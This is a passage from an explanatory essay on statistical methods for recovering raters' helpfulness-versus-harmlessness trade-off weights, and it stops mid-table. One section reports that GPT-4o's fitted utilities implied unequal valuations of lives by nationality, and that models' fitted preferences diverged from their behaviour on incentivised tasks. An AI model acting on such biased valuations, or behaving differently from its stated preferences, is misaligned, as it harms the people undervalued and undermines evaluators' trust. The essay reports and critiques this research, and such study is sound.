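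With more data, the estimate would become more precise but still be wrong. Counting would still give the right interval. The analyst could also keep the logistic model and let β depend on something that predicts difficulty, such as response length, but this works only if they know what makes the questions difficult.

When an analyst pools choices from different people, the more consistent people can have more influence on the estimated weight. Suppose one rater has coefficients of 0.04 on helpfulness and 0.04 on harmlessness, so w is 1. Another is noisier, with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.03, so w is 3. If the differences between responses are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and a regression on the pooled choices recovers the average coefficients, 0.025 and 0.035. Their ratio is 1.4, although the average of the two weights is 2. The first rater has four times as much influence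 on the result because their choices respond more strongly to the options. If the raters who care most about harmlessness are also the least consistent, the pooled weight will understate how much the group cares about it.

With larger differences between raters, the pooled choices may not fit any model of this type. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) makes this point for a related model with normally distributed errors. If people differ in their average values and in how much those values vary, the group's choice probability is an average of individual curves and need not have the same form as any of them. Estimating a weight for each rater and then combining the weights is therefore safer. When there are too few choices per rater to do this, a reasonable compromise is a hierarchical model, which estimates each rater's w and β together with their spread across the group.

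### Choices and valuations under noise

Uneven noise can also make one stable preference look like two different ones. Economists have often found that people's choices between options disagree with the values they put on those options. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble, and also state how much money each is worth to them. More people choose the safer gamble than value it above the riskier one. Some researchers conclude that people have no stable preferences to measure, and others that at least one of the methods is biased.

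*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. In its model, each person has a fixed indifference value, the amount that would make two options equally attractive. When people state a value, they report this amount plus a random error. When they choose, they compare the offer with this amount plus a different random error, which may be larger or smaller. A multiple price list, the economists' version of an anchored menu, counts as a valuation.

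Suppose a rater regards 13 helpfulness points as equal to 10 harmlessness points. Their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points when they state a value and 4 when they choose. If the analyst offers 15 helpfulness points for 10 harmlessness points, the rater accepts 69% of the time, but 84% of their stated values would be below 15, implying that they should accept. The gap of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in noise. If preferences are stable and errors are symmetric, the two percentages only have to be on the same side of 50%.

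The test for a group also depends on how preferences and noise vary between people. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of choices and valuations are possible under several assumptions, and applied the results to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent studies. The table gives the share of experiments in which the data reject stable preferences at the 5% level.

| Assumptions in addition to stable preferences | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
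|---|---|---|
| Choices and valuations are equally noisy (the usual test) | 67% | 55% |
| Noise and preferences are symmetric, and unrelated to each other | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

Noise can therefore account for most of the apparent inconsistency in these experiments, but the tests in the lower rows are very permissive. For example, if 30% of a group chose the safer option while the valuations of 75% implied that they preferred it, a test that allows only symmetric noise would still classify the results as compatible with stable preferences.

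The recent studies allowed a stricter test because the same people made both choices and valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups of experiments, averaging 815 people each, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed. The average preference differed significantly between choices and valuations in 77% of the groups by one estimation method and 82% by another. So stable preferences plus noise did not explain the data when the test was powerful enough to detect a difference.

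Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half the groups and less in the other half, which is not what earlier research would suggest. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and more cautious in their valuations when the gamble had three outcomes. A failed test can't show whether the preferences or the assumptions were at fault, and the assumption of normality may be responsible for some of the rejections. Valuations were visibly lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean.

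Choices were about twice as variable as valuations. If both reflect the same preferences, a menu or a stated amount should give a more precise estimate of w than the same number of separate pairwise choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues still recommend collecting both, because the way a question is presented could bias either one, and researchers can detect a disagreement between them only if the same people provide both.

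An analyst who checks one method against the other has to allow for regression to the mean. Suppose the average w in a group is 1.1 and one rater's menu gives 1.8. An estimate that far above the average probably includes some upward error, so the rater's true w is likely to be lower than 1.8. When offered a trade at a threshold of 1.8, they should therefore accept the helpfulness more than half the time. An analyst who expected 50% would wrongly conclude that the rater's weight had changed.

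### Asking for the ratio itself

In a pairwise choice, the strength of a preference shows only through the pattern of errors. If a rater always picks A over B, A could be worth twice as much as B or a thousand times as much. A graded comparison asks for the size directly, as in "A is five times as valuable as B". The analyst can model each answer as

log(stated ratio) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

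and find the values that minimise the sum of squared errors. Logarithms make "five times as valuable" and "one-fifth as valuable" equally large judgements in opposite directions. To estimate w this way, the analyst would ask how many times as valuable 10 harmlessness points are as 10 helpfulness points.

If a person's answers are consistent, the ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. In practice, answers can be far from consistent. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) asked six researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Each researcher spent one to two hours comparing them. The software sorted the documents during the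 comparisons, so nobody could express a cycle, but their ratios could still conflict.

One researcher, Misha Yagudin, judged document M to be twice as valuable as L, L to be 100 times as valuable as K, and K to be twice as valuable as J. Together, these answers make M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. NunoSempere combined conflicting answers by taking the geometric mean of the ratios implied by all the chains of comparisons that led steadily up or down from one document to another. For these four answers alone, that gives √(400 × 33), or about 115.

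Ryan Carey suggested least squares on a log scale in a comment on the study. For the same four answers, it gives 62. This is closer to the direct answer of 33 than to 400 because the 400 combines the errors of three judgements, while the direct answer has the error of only one. If all the errors are equally large, the direct answer should get three times the weight of the 400. Least squares also measures how much the answers conflict, because it changes each of the four by a factor of nearly 1.9 to make them consistent.

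The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about the ratios. Fin Moorhouse valued the top document at about 10^5.1 times the bottom one, and Gavin Leech at about 10^12.6 times. Leech had taken particular care to be consistent, yet two of his documents differed by a factor of 10 through one chain of comparisons and 50,000 through another. NunoSempere had hoped to use the combined estimates as a standard unit of research value, but after seeing the results he doubted that either the individual or the combined estimates were good enough.

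These disagreements arose partly because the question was hard and ambiguous. Some participants were unsure what "value" meant, and one said he had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made. Comparing 10 points of harmlessness with 10 points of helpfulness would be easier, and raters' answers would probably be nearer to 1, where there is less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. But the study shows that people can agree on a ranking and still give very different ratios, and that even people who work with numbers can state ratios confidently without having a stable one in mind.

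### Exchange rates inferred from language models

The same statistical methods can produce a ratio from choices in which nobody explicitly offered the trade. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used them to estimate how language models weigh human lives against one another. They reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Getting from the model's answers to this figure took four steps:

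1. The researchers described two states of the world, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from terminal illness. They asked which state the model preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability.
2. They gave each outcome a utility that varies at random around a mean μ with its own variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They chose the means and variances that best matched the model's answers.
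3. For each country, they fitted a curve to the estimated utilities, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people saved.
4. They found the numbers of people at which two countries' curves have the same utility. The ratio of those numbers is the exchange rate.

If two countries have the same slope a, and their intercepts b differ by 4.6, the exchange rate is exp(4.6/a). With a slope of 2, this is about 10. Multiplying every utility by a constant multiplies both a and the difference in b by that constant, so the scale cancels, as it does for w. Giving each outcome its own variance also allows for some uneven noise. If the slopes differ, however, there is no single exchange rate, because the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

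The rate is also very sensitive to the slope. If a were 0.2 instead of 2, the same difference in intercepts would give a rate of nearly ten billion. A low slope means that the model's answers hardly depend on the number of people, so a slight preference for any option that mentions one country could make the model seem willing to make an absurd trade. This may be why a chart in *Utility Engineering* includes a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ between the wellbeing of particular individuals.

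Critics object that GPT-4o answered short questions about which of two descriptions it preferred, and never faced a decision to sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. The descriptions did not clearly exclude each other, so the model could have treated them as two pieces of news. For example, hearing that somebody in the United States had been saved from malaria might be worse news than hearing the same about somebody in Nigeria, because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. Someone could prefer the Nigerian news while valuing the two lives equally.

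One critic reran the experiment with the released code, but stated in each option that the people in the other option would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller for both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The change should have made no difference if the original question had already implied these deaths.

The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world against a common background, and that adding deaths to a description makes it a different state. He accepted that the paper should have been clearer about whether the options were mutually exclusive. He said the malaria example did not apply because terminal illness exists everywhere. He added that several other phrasings gave similar rates, and that the analysis left out cases where the logarithmic curve fitted poorly. Asking the model to reason before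 answering brought the rates much closer to 1, and he compared this change to the difference between people's quick and considered judgements.

There is good evidence for the reply's claim that the answers follow a pattern. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. But the ratio of ten to one is not a general fact about GPT-4o, because it changes when the model reasons first or when the question spells out who dies. A good statistical fit would also not show that human raters had understood the options as a trade. The analyst can test this by stating the implied trade explicitly and checking whether the rater then picks each side about half the time.

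*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) comes closer to a direct trade, using a logistic model of choices to estimate how much language models would pay for features such as a view or the option to cancel. For three larger language models, swapping the order of the options left the coefficients similar, though some order bias remained. Order affected smaller models so much that the researchers couldn't fit the logistic model to their choices. Even when averaged over both orders, the larger models valued the view less than people do and the option to cancel more.

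Fitted utilities may also fail to predict what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities by the method of *Utility Engineering*, and in all 28 cases they predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The researchers then gave the models tasks in a pretend competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. They compared entries written for outcomes that the model ranked near the top with those for outcomes it ranked near the bottom. The paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a system may not act on the fitted weights even when they accurately predict its questionnaire choices.

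## Whether people have one weight to recover

Every method described so far returns a number, even for a rater who has no stable weight. The best evidence that raters do have stable weights comes from moral choices, where we might expect people to be especially inconsistent.

### Choices between civilians and soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war that it is certain to win. Bombing the enemy's cities would bring a faster surrender, so the more civilians the country kills, the fewer soldiers die. Participants chose from 21 menus, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They answered all 21 twice, once for each of two versions of the war. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers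 were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers were volunteers.

The researchers checked the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which economists use to test whether choices from different menus could come from one ranking. Picking x from a menu that also contains y reveals that x is at least as good as y. If the menu contains an option plainly better than z, the pick also reveals that x is strictly better than z. Transitivity links these relations into chains across menus. Someone violates the axiom if their choices reveal that x is at least as good as y, directly or through a chain, and another choice reveals that y is strictly better than x.

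The menus below come from the study, but the picks are invented. Each pair of numbers gives civilian deaths, then soldier deaths, in millions.

| Menu | Options | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 6), (1, 4), (2, 2), (3, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Second | (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 0) | (3, 2) |

The first pick shows that the person considers (1, 4) at least as good as (2, 2). Since (2, 2) involves fewer deaths than (3, 2), (1, 4) must be better than (3, 2) for them. But they pick (3, 2) from the second menu, which also offers (1, 4). This is a cycle, and like those in the anchored menus, it relies on one comparison that the person never made.

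A participant could violate the axiom up to 152 times. Simulated people who chose at random had a median of 61 violations, and about 1% had none. Among the real participants, 71% had none in the baseline war, and 77% or 78% had none in the other two versions. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who followed a consistent ranking except for one random mistake in 21 choices. Only 39% of them had no violations, a smaller share than among the real participants.

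In the baseline war, 31% of participants either always spared every civilian or always saved every soldier, which satisfies the axiom automatically. The test was harder for those who picked an intermediate option at least once, and 59% of them still had no violations.

This is strong evidence that most people ordered the outcomes consistently, but the choices are also evidence against a constant ratio. Someone who always values one civilian as much as w soldiers should kill no civilians when each civilian death saves fewer than w soldiers, and as many as the menu allows when each saves more. They would choose an intermediate option only if exactly indifferent. Yet 64% of participants chose an intermediate option in the baseline war, and those who did so compromised in more than half of the menus that allowed it. At most about 36% of participants therefore fit a constant ratio, and for most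 of these the menus could not determine what the ratio was. The 17% who always minimised total deaths could have any w below 1.17, and the 14% who always spared every civilian could have any w above 7.

The researchers fitted a curve to the average answers, and its parameters show how the ratio changes. In the baseline war, they imply roughly

soldiers worth one civilian = 1.25 × √(soldiers surviving / civilians surviving)

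One more surviving civilian is worth 1.25 soldiers when equal numbers of each survive, and 2.5 when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive. The ratio also depends on the story. With equal numbers of survivors, it is about 2.1 if the soldiers had volunteered and about 1 if the civilians had supported the war. The curve describes an average and may not fit any one person, but 78% of participants changed some of their answers between the two versions.

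These changes seem to reflect the situation rather than carelessness. A rater could reasonably give harmlessness more weight when a response endangers a bystander than when it endangers only the user who asked for it. That rater would be consistent within each situation but use a different weight w in each.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues designed the study to test the dual-process theory of moral judgement associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes it as a claim about two independent processes. One is slow and deliberate and typically favours the best consequences. The other is fast and emotional and typically favours judgements that don't depend on consequences, such as refusing to kill a bystander. In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that dilemmas feel intractable because these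 processes produce absolute demands that people can't weigh against each other. If so, nobody should feel that a compromise is right.

Greene objected in a published letter that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that he had missed their main point, which was that the theory has to explain compromises that also satisfy the axiom. They argued that it includes no step that searches for the best available option. They accepted that, under his theory, people could respond to the number of lives at stake. But when simulated people had no ranking of their own and responded to those numbers as participants did on average, they violated the axiom a median of 45 times. In a separate commentary, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene wrote that the theory "gets much right,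 but needs revision".

The compromises are good evidence against absolute demands, but they don't prove that people weigh one value against the other. A person could satisfy the axiom on all 21 menus without any weighing, by always picking the middle option and, when two options share the middle, taking the one with fewer civilian deaths. This contradicts the original study's claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy the axiom. Not everybody can have followed this rule, because participants on average saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But Beauchamp and colleagues found that people choosing from menus of gambles are drawn towards the middle, and the participants in this study may have been too.

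### Multiplying ratios

A more direct test is to ask for several ratios and check whether they multiply consistently, as in the comparisons of research documents. Suppose a rater says that a harmlessness point is worth two honesty points and an honesty point is worth three helpfulness points. A harmlessness point should then be worth six helpfulness points. If the rater says four, no set of fixed weights fits all three answers, and the analyst could report a w of 4 or 6 depending on which answers they used.

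Health economists have tried this with the person trade-off, which asks how many patients of one kind would be as valuable to treat as a given number of another kind. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya (2003) interviewed 130 people in York about patients who would die within days without treatment. Participants ranked patients of five ages, from 5 to 70, by whom they would give five more years of life. They then answered person trade-off questions about patients of the ages they had ranked first, third and fifth.

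In one group, people said on average that treating 59 patients of the age they ranked third was as good as treating 100 of the age they ranked fifth, and that treating 52 of the age they ranked first was as good as treating 100 of the third. Multiplying these two ratios implies that treating about 31 patients of the first-ranked age should be as good as treating 100 of the fifth, but the average answer when people were asked directly was 43. In the two groups whose questions started from 1,000 patients instead of 100, the direct answers were about one and a half times as high as predicted. In the remaining group, the average direct answer roughly matched the prediction.

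Few individuals came close to passing, but that alone is weak evidence, because small errors in three answers can make the equation fail. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence, since random error would not usually push three groups out of four the same way. Dolan and Tsuchiya suggest that people care about the difference between the two numbers as well as their ratio. Accepting 31 patients in place of 100 means 69 fewer people live, and accepting 310 in place of 1,000 means 690 fewer do. Someone who minds this would resist extreme ratios, and more so when the numbers are large.

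The averages matched much better once the researchers excluded people whose trade-off between the first and fifth ages was not the most extreme of their three. They conclude that ratios hold on average among the remaining people. But this rule excludes people because their direct answers were too high, so it would narrow the gap even if nobody had a stable ratio. It also removed up to 41% of a group. In three of the four groups, about three-quarters of those who remained still gave a direct answer above the predicted one.

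In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses* (Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues, 2004), students compared four chronic health states and a fatal one in every possible pair. None of the 39 students in the analysis met a minimum standard for the product test. Increasing the number of patients in the questions from 10 to 100 did not improve the results.

Person trade-offs may be a harsh test, because people also have views about sharing treatment fairly between groups and may not want to express those views as ratios. Points of helpfulness don't raise this problem. The test is also easy to run. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a plan for a survey on the value of health gains at different ages, includes a version of it and notes that each person must answer at least three questions that chain together. An analyst with three attributes could add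 those questions to any elicitation.

### Preferences that form during the questions

Many psychologists explain such failures by saying that people don't have most of their preferences ready in advance, but work them out when asked. On this view, the form of the question helps determine the answer. Slovic reviews the evidence in *The Construction of Preference*. Much of it concerns preference reversals, in which the same person gives opposite answers to the same question asked in two ways.

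In 1973, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each was worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that asking for a price draws people's attention to the amounts they could win, because a price is also an amount of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

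Another study in Slovic's review concerns a trade-off much closer to w. When people chose directly between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

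Unequal noise can't explain this disagreement between choices and valuations, though O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that it can explain many others. Suppose errors are symmetric, so that each person's answer agrees with their true preference at least half the time. If 4% of the matching answers favoured the programme that saved more lives, at most 8% of people truly preferred it. Even if all of them chose it and everyone else guessed, it would have received only 54% of the choices.

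Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed that people give the more important attribute extra weight when they choose, because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to act on and defend. Matching requires them to consider amounts. If raters consider harmlessness more important than helpfulness, pairwise choices would therefore give a higher w than asking the same raters how many helpfulness points would make up for a loss of harmlessness.

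Showing options two at a time can also affect the trade-off, according to three experiments in *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*. Suppose someone prefers £9 for certain to a 50% chance of £25. Dividing both chances by five leaves a 20% chance of £9 or a 10% chance of £25, and under the standard theory of choice the person should still prefer the £9. In pairwise choices, many people switched to the larger prize, and far fewer switched the other way. In the first experiment, the same people also ranked 20 options from best to worst, and in their rankings this imbalance disappeared in all four cases tested. In the later experiments, the imbalance was weaker under ranking in most cases.

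The paper's explanation is that when people compare only two lotteries, a gap of 5 or 10 percentage points in the chance of winning looks negligible, so they choose by the prize. Among 20 options with a wide range of chances, they weigh chances and prizes more evenly. The cycles in the pairwise choices support this. Of 159 people, 17 chose in a cycle of the kind that ignoring small gaps would produce, and five chose in a cycle in the opposite direction. The rankings did not fully fit the standard theory either, so they don't reveal a perfectly orderly preference. But if a developer shows raters only pairs, small differences in harmlessness could count for less than they would in a longer list.

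### What a defender of stable weights can answer

People may be consistent within one method even if two methods disagree. In a 1990 study, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals involved intransitive preferences, and that the rest came from differences between choosing and pricing. The war study shows the same consistency within a method. The analyst could therefore use one method throughout, but w would then depend on both the rater and the method, and a developer would need a reason to prefer the w from choices to the w from matching.

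Economists who doubted the early results found that preference reversals survived higher stakes and clearer instructions. Two teams later eliminated them in experimental markets, where people faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost money whenever they were inconsistent. These people may have had stable preferences that they needed practice to express, or they may have learned to give consistent answers. The final answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Either way, most raters work without such feedback, so their first answers may be closer to those in the early experiments than to those in the markets.

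Even if people construct their preferences, some constructions are better than others. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should work as architects building "a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists uncovering something that already exists. An analyst following this advice would ask about the same trade-off in several ways, show raters where their answers conflict and let them decide what to change, as Baron did. Raters might endorse the resulting w on reflection, but the analyst could not claim to have recovered it from their original choices.

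### Rules that use no weight

A rater can also be perfectly stable and still have no w, if they choose by a rule that never trades one attribute against another. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules in decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, drawing on interviews that Keswani and colleagues published in 2025. Some participants applied a threshold, caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences. The paper also discusses a rule from earlier research, under which people choose based on the most prominent feature that differs between the options.

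A counting rule can't settle a conflict between two attributes, because each response wins on one. The decision then depends on something else. With three attributes, counting can also produce cycles without any mistakes. Suppose an invented rater scores three responses on helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 |
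| B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 |

B beats A on harmlessness and clarity, A beats C on helpfulness and harmlessness, and C beats B on helpfulness and clarity.

Thresholds are harder to detect because they don't always cause cycles. Suppose another rater considers a response safe if it scores at least 50 on harmlessness. This rater always picks a safe response over an unsafe one, and otherwise picks the more helpful response. The analyst presents 40 pairs, four at each of the ten thresholds for w from 0.2 to 2.0. In three of each four, only the more harmless response is safe, and in the fourth, both responses are safe.

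The rater picks the more harmless response in 30 of the 40 pairs, spread evenly across the thresholds. Any w above 2.0 therefore fits best, with a consistency score of 75%. If the analyst had instead used one pair of the first kind and three of the second at each threshold, any w below 0.2 would have fit best, again with a score of 75%, even though the rater followed the same rule without error in both cases.

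Each estimate also predicts choices the rater would never make. With w = 2.1, a response with h = 50 and s = 90 scores higher than one with h = 85 and s = 70, but both are safe, so the rater would take the second and gain 35 helpfulness points. With w = 0.1, a response with h = 90 and s = 45 scores higher than one with h = 85 and s = 55, but the rater considers the first unsafe and would take the second.

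This rater violates the assumption that each harmlessness point adds the same amount of value. Checking for cycles or for violations of the axiom would not reveal this, because all of the rater's choices fit a single ranking. For example, a score of V = h + 101 for a safe response and V = h for an unsafe one reproduces every choice, apart from ties. To detect the violation, the analyst would have to compare pairs that have the same threshold for w but lie at different points on the harmlessness scale.

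Cousins and colleagues propose a model that can learn such steps. It transforms each feature by a rule, which might be a threshold, a curve or a straight line, learned from the person's choices. It then combines the results, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. A fixed w is the special case in which the rules for both attributes are straight lines. On the kidney data, the model predicted choices as well as or better than earlier approaches. When two models predict equally well, accuracy can't show which one describes how people decide, and the difference matters when a developer applies the model to responses unlike those in the data.

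*A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice* explains that standard choice methods also assume continuity, which means that enough of one desirable attribute can always compensate for less of another. Giving one attribute absolute priority violates this assumption. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a survey on primary care, tested for such priority by looking for people who always chose the option with the best level of one attribute and also ranked that attribute as the most important. It then ran the analysis with and without them. As with raters who never switch in an anchored menu, the test can't distinguish absolute priority from a very high weight. The same ambiguity applies to the 14% who spared every civilian in the war study.

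### Values that may have no exchange rate

Some people argue that certain values can't be put on one scale. The mathematical psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, wrote that people have "many different and incommensurable" goals, and that there may be nothing for them to maximise. If he is right, neither the rater nor the method is at fault when there is no w to recover.

The argument depends on showing that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor as good as another. Suppose a rater compares a full answer about the dose of a dangerous medicine with a guarded one and can't say which is better. The analyst then adds a useful sentence to the full answer. If the original answers had been equally good, the full answer would now be better, but the rater may still be unable to say which is better. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and its conclusion is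 that the original answers were not equally good. No w can reproduce this pattern, because V = h + w·s always makes one response better or the two equal.

A rater with a definite w might behave the same way, which weakens the argument. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, comparisons this close are the hardest, so a rater could fail to notice a small but real improvement. The test is more persuasive when the rater has plenty of time and the improvement is obvious, but it can't fully distinguish incomparable values from values that are hard to compare.

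The usual reply is that people must choose anyway, which is a good reason to set a weight but doesn't show that raters already had one. The chat system has to send one of the two answers, just as a hospital has to give the kidney to one of the patients, so the system's designers will settle the trade-off whether or not they state it. But a person who has to choose between incomparable options might toss a coin, and a model fitted to the tosses would still return a number.

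The two positions lead to different reports of the same data. Suppose a rater always picks the more harmless response when the threshold is below 1, picks the more helpful one when it is above 2, and says neither is better when it is between 1 and 2. Someone who believes the rater has a definite w would treat the gap as noise and estimate a w of about 1.5. Someone who accepts incomparability would report the range from 1 to 2 and leave the developer to choose a value within it and defend that choice as their own.

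Forced choices hide this difference, so the analyst has to let raters decline to choose. The "equally good" button that Gerasimou's experiment suggests would combine true ties with cases the rater can't compare. Adding a "can't compare" button, and following up with a slightly improved version of one response, would help separate them. Some reward models can train on such answers, as a later section explains.

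## What ordinary preference labels reveal about raters' weights

Menus, sliders and extra buttons all require new work from raters, whereas developers already have large datasets of ordinary preference labels, each recording which of two written responses a rater picked. If those labels determined w, nobody would need to elicit it separately. The question is whether w is identified, meaning that unlimited labels of this kind would narrow it to one value. If it isn't, collecting more labels reduces random error but still leaves w undetermined.

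### Gaps in the trade-offs on offer

In an invented dataset, half the pairs come from innocent prompts, where the responses differ mostly in helpfulness, and half from dangerous prompts, where they differ mostly in harmlessness. These are the two pairs whose thresholds lie closest together:

| Prompt | Extra helpfulness of one response | Extra harmlessness of the other | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
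| Innocent | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |

All the other innocent pairs have thresholds above 3, and all the other dangerous pairs have thresholds below 0.5. Raters with w values of 0.6 and 2.9 would both pick the more helpful response to every innocent prompt and the more harmless response to every dangerous one, so even a million labels wouldn't distinguish them. A reward model trained on the labels could end up with any w between 0.5 and 3, and the difference would matter only later, when the chat system wrote responses with a threshold of 1 or 2.

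Raters make errors, and the error rates might seem to fill the gap. Suppose raters pick the more helpful response 90% of the time in the innocent pair and 10% of the time in the dangerous one. Since the two error rates are equal, w should be the value at which the two choices are equally hard. But that value depends on what makes a choice hard:

| Assumption about errors | Estimate of w |
|---|---|
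| They depend on the difference in value (Bradley-Terry model) | 0.78 |
| They depend on Shubatt and Yang's ratio | 1.22 |
| They depend on the distance between w and the threshold | 1.75 |

All three models fit the two percentages perfectly, so the estimate depends on which assumption about errors is used. Only pairs with thresholds inside the gap could show which assumption is right.

### Two groups that look like one noisy rater

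Better coverage doesn't help if the analyst pools people with different weights. Suppose half the raters have a w of 0.5, the other half have a w of 3, and nobody makes mistakes. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry model that best fits their pooled choices, assuming equal numbers of labels at each threshold and the same difference in harmlessness in every pair.

| Threshold | Raters with w = 0.5 | Raters with w = 3 | Share picking the more helpful response | Share predicted by the model |
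|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | more harmless | more harmless | 0% | 19% |
| 0.75 | more helpful | more harmless | 50% | 27% |
| 1.25 | more helpful | more harmless | 50% | 38% |
| 1.75 | more helpful | more harmless | 50% | 50% |
| 2.25 | more helpful | more harmless | 50% | 62% |
| 2.75 | more helpful | more harmless | 50% | 73% |
| 3.25 | more helpful | more helpful | 100% | 81% |

The fitted w is 1.75, a weight no rater holds, and the model treats the disagreement between the groups as random error around it. The poor fit is obvious in the table because the analyst knows every threshold and has many labels at each. It would be hard to see with written responses, where the thresholds are unknown and each pair has only one label.

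The fitted weight also differs from the weight most raters hold. If 60% of the raters had a w of 3, the majority would pick the more harmless response at every threshold below 3, but the fitted w would rise only to about 2.1. A developer who records which rater gave each label can avoid this problem, since each rater's choices are perfectly consistent.

### Choosing the best of three

Without rater identities, asking raters to pick the best of three responses can separate the two explanations. Suppose A has h = 70 and s = 40, B has h = 60 and s = 50, and C is a reworded version of B with the same scores. If half the raters have a w of 0.5 and half have a w of 3, the first half prefer A to B or C, the second half prefer B or C to A, and everyone guesses between B and C. If instead every rater has a w of 1, all three responses are worth the same and everyone guesses on every pair. Each pair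 splits 50–50 in both cases. When raters choose among all three, however, the mixed weights give A 50% and B and C 25% each, while a shared w of 1 gives each response a third.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that the values people place on a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each response and a correlation for each pair. Raters with different weights would produce such correlations, because a rater who values one guarded answer highly tends to value others highly too.

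No number of pairwise choices can determine the correlations. With three responses, fixing the origin and unit of the scale leaves four unknowns, two for the averages and two for the pattern of spread and correlation, but the pairs give only three probabilities. If people also pick the best of three, the analyst can work out how often they hold each of the six possible rankings, which gives five independent numbers. The proof draws the distribution as a hill over a plane that three lines cut into six slices, one for each ranking. It shows that the shares of the hill in the six slices determine its centre and shape. For larger sets, the analyst solves each group of three and uses the pairs that groups share to put them all on one scale.

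In simulated data where all the options were equally popular but strongly correlated, a model trained on best-of-three choices predicted 79% of new choices, and the same model trained on pairs predicted 50%. On real preferences about films, jokes and sushi, best-of-three training improved accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. But a simpler model that ignores correlations did about as well on the real data, so knowing the correlations added little to these predictions. None of these tests involved comparing written answers to a prompt. Adding a third option may also change the trade-off itself, and Butler and Pogrebna accept that this may have happened in their experiment with lotteries.

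### Attention and default choices

Suppose every rater has the same w and the thresholds cover the whole range. The labels may still fail to identify w, because a 50–50 split can mean that two responses are equally good or that raters couldn't see the difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with two extra quantities:

log-odds of picking A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

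The default covers anything that favours one response regardless of its value, such as its position on the screen. Attention measures how strongly a real difference affects the choice. Xing motivates the formula with the theory of rational inattention but doesn't derive it in full. In that theory, people decide how closely to look at something by weighing the benefit of the information against the effort of getting it, so attention falls as the effort rises.

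If attention and defaults can differ from pair to pair, choice probabilities can't separate them from value. Suppose one response is 20 points more helpful, the other is 10 points more harmless, and raters pick the more helpful one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Each row below explains that figure exactly:

| Assumed w | Value of the more helpful response minus the other | Attention | Default |
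|---|---|---|---|
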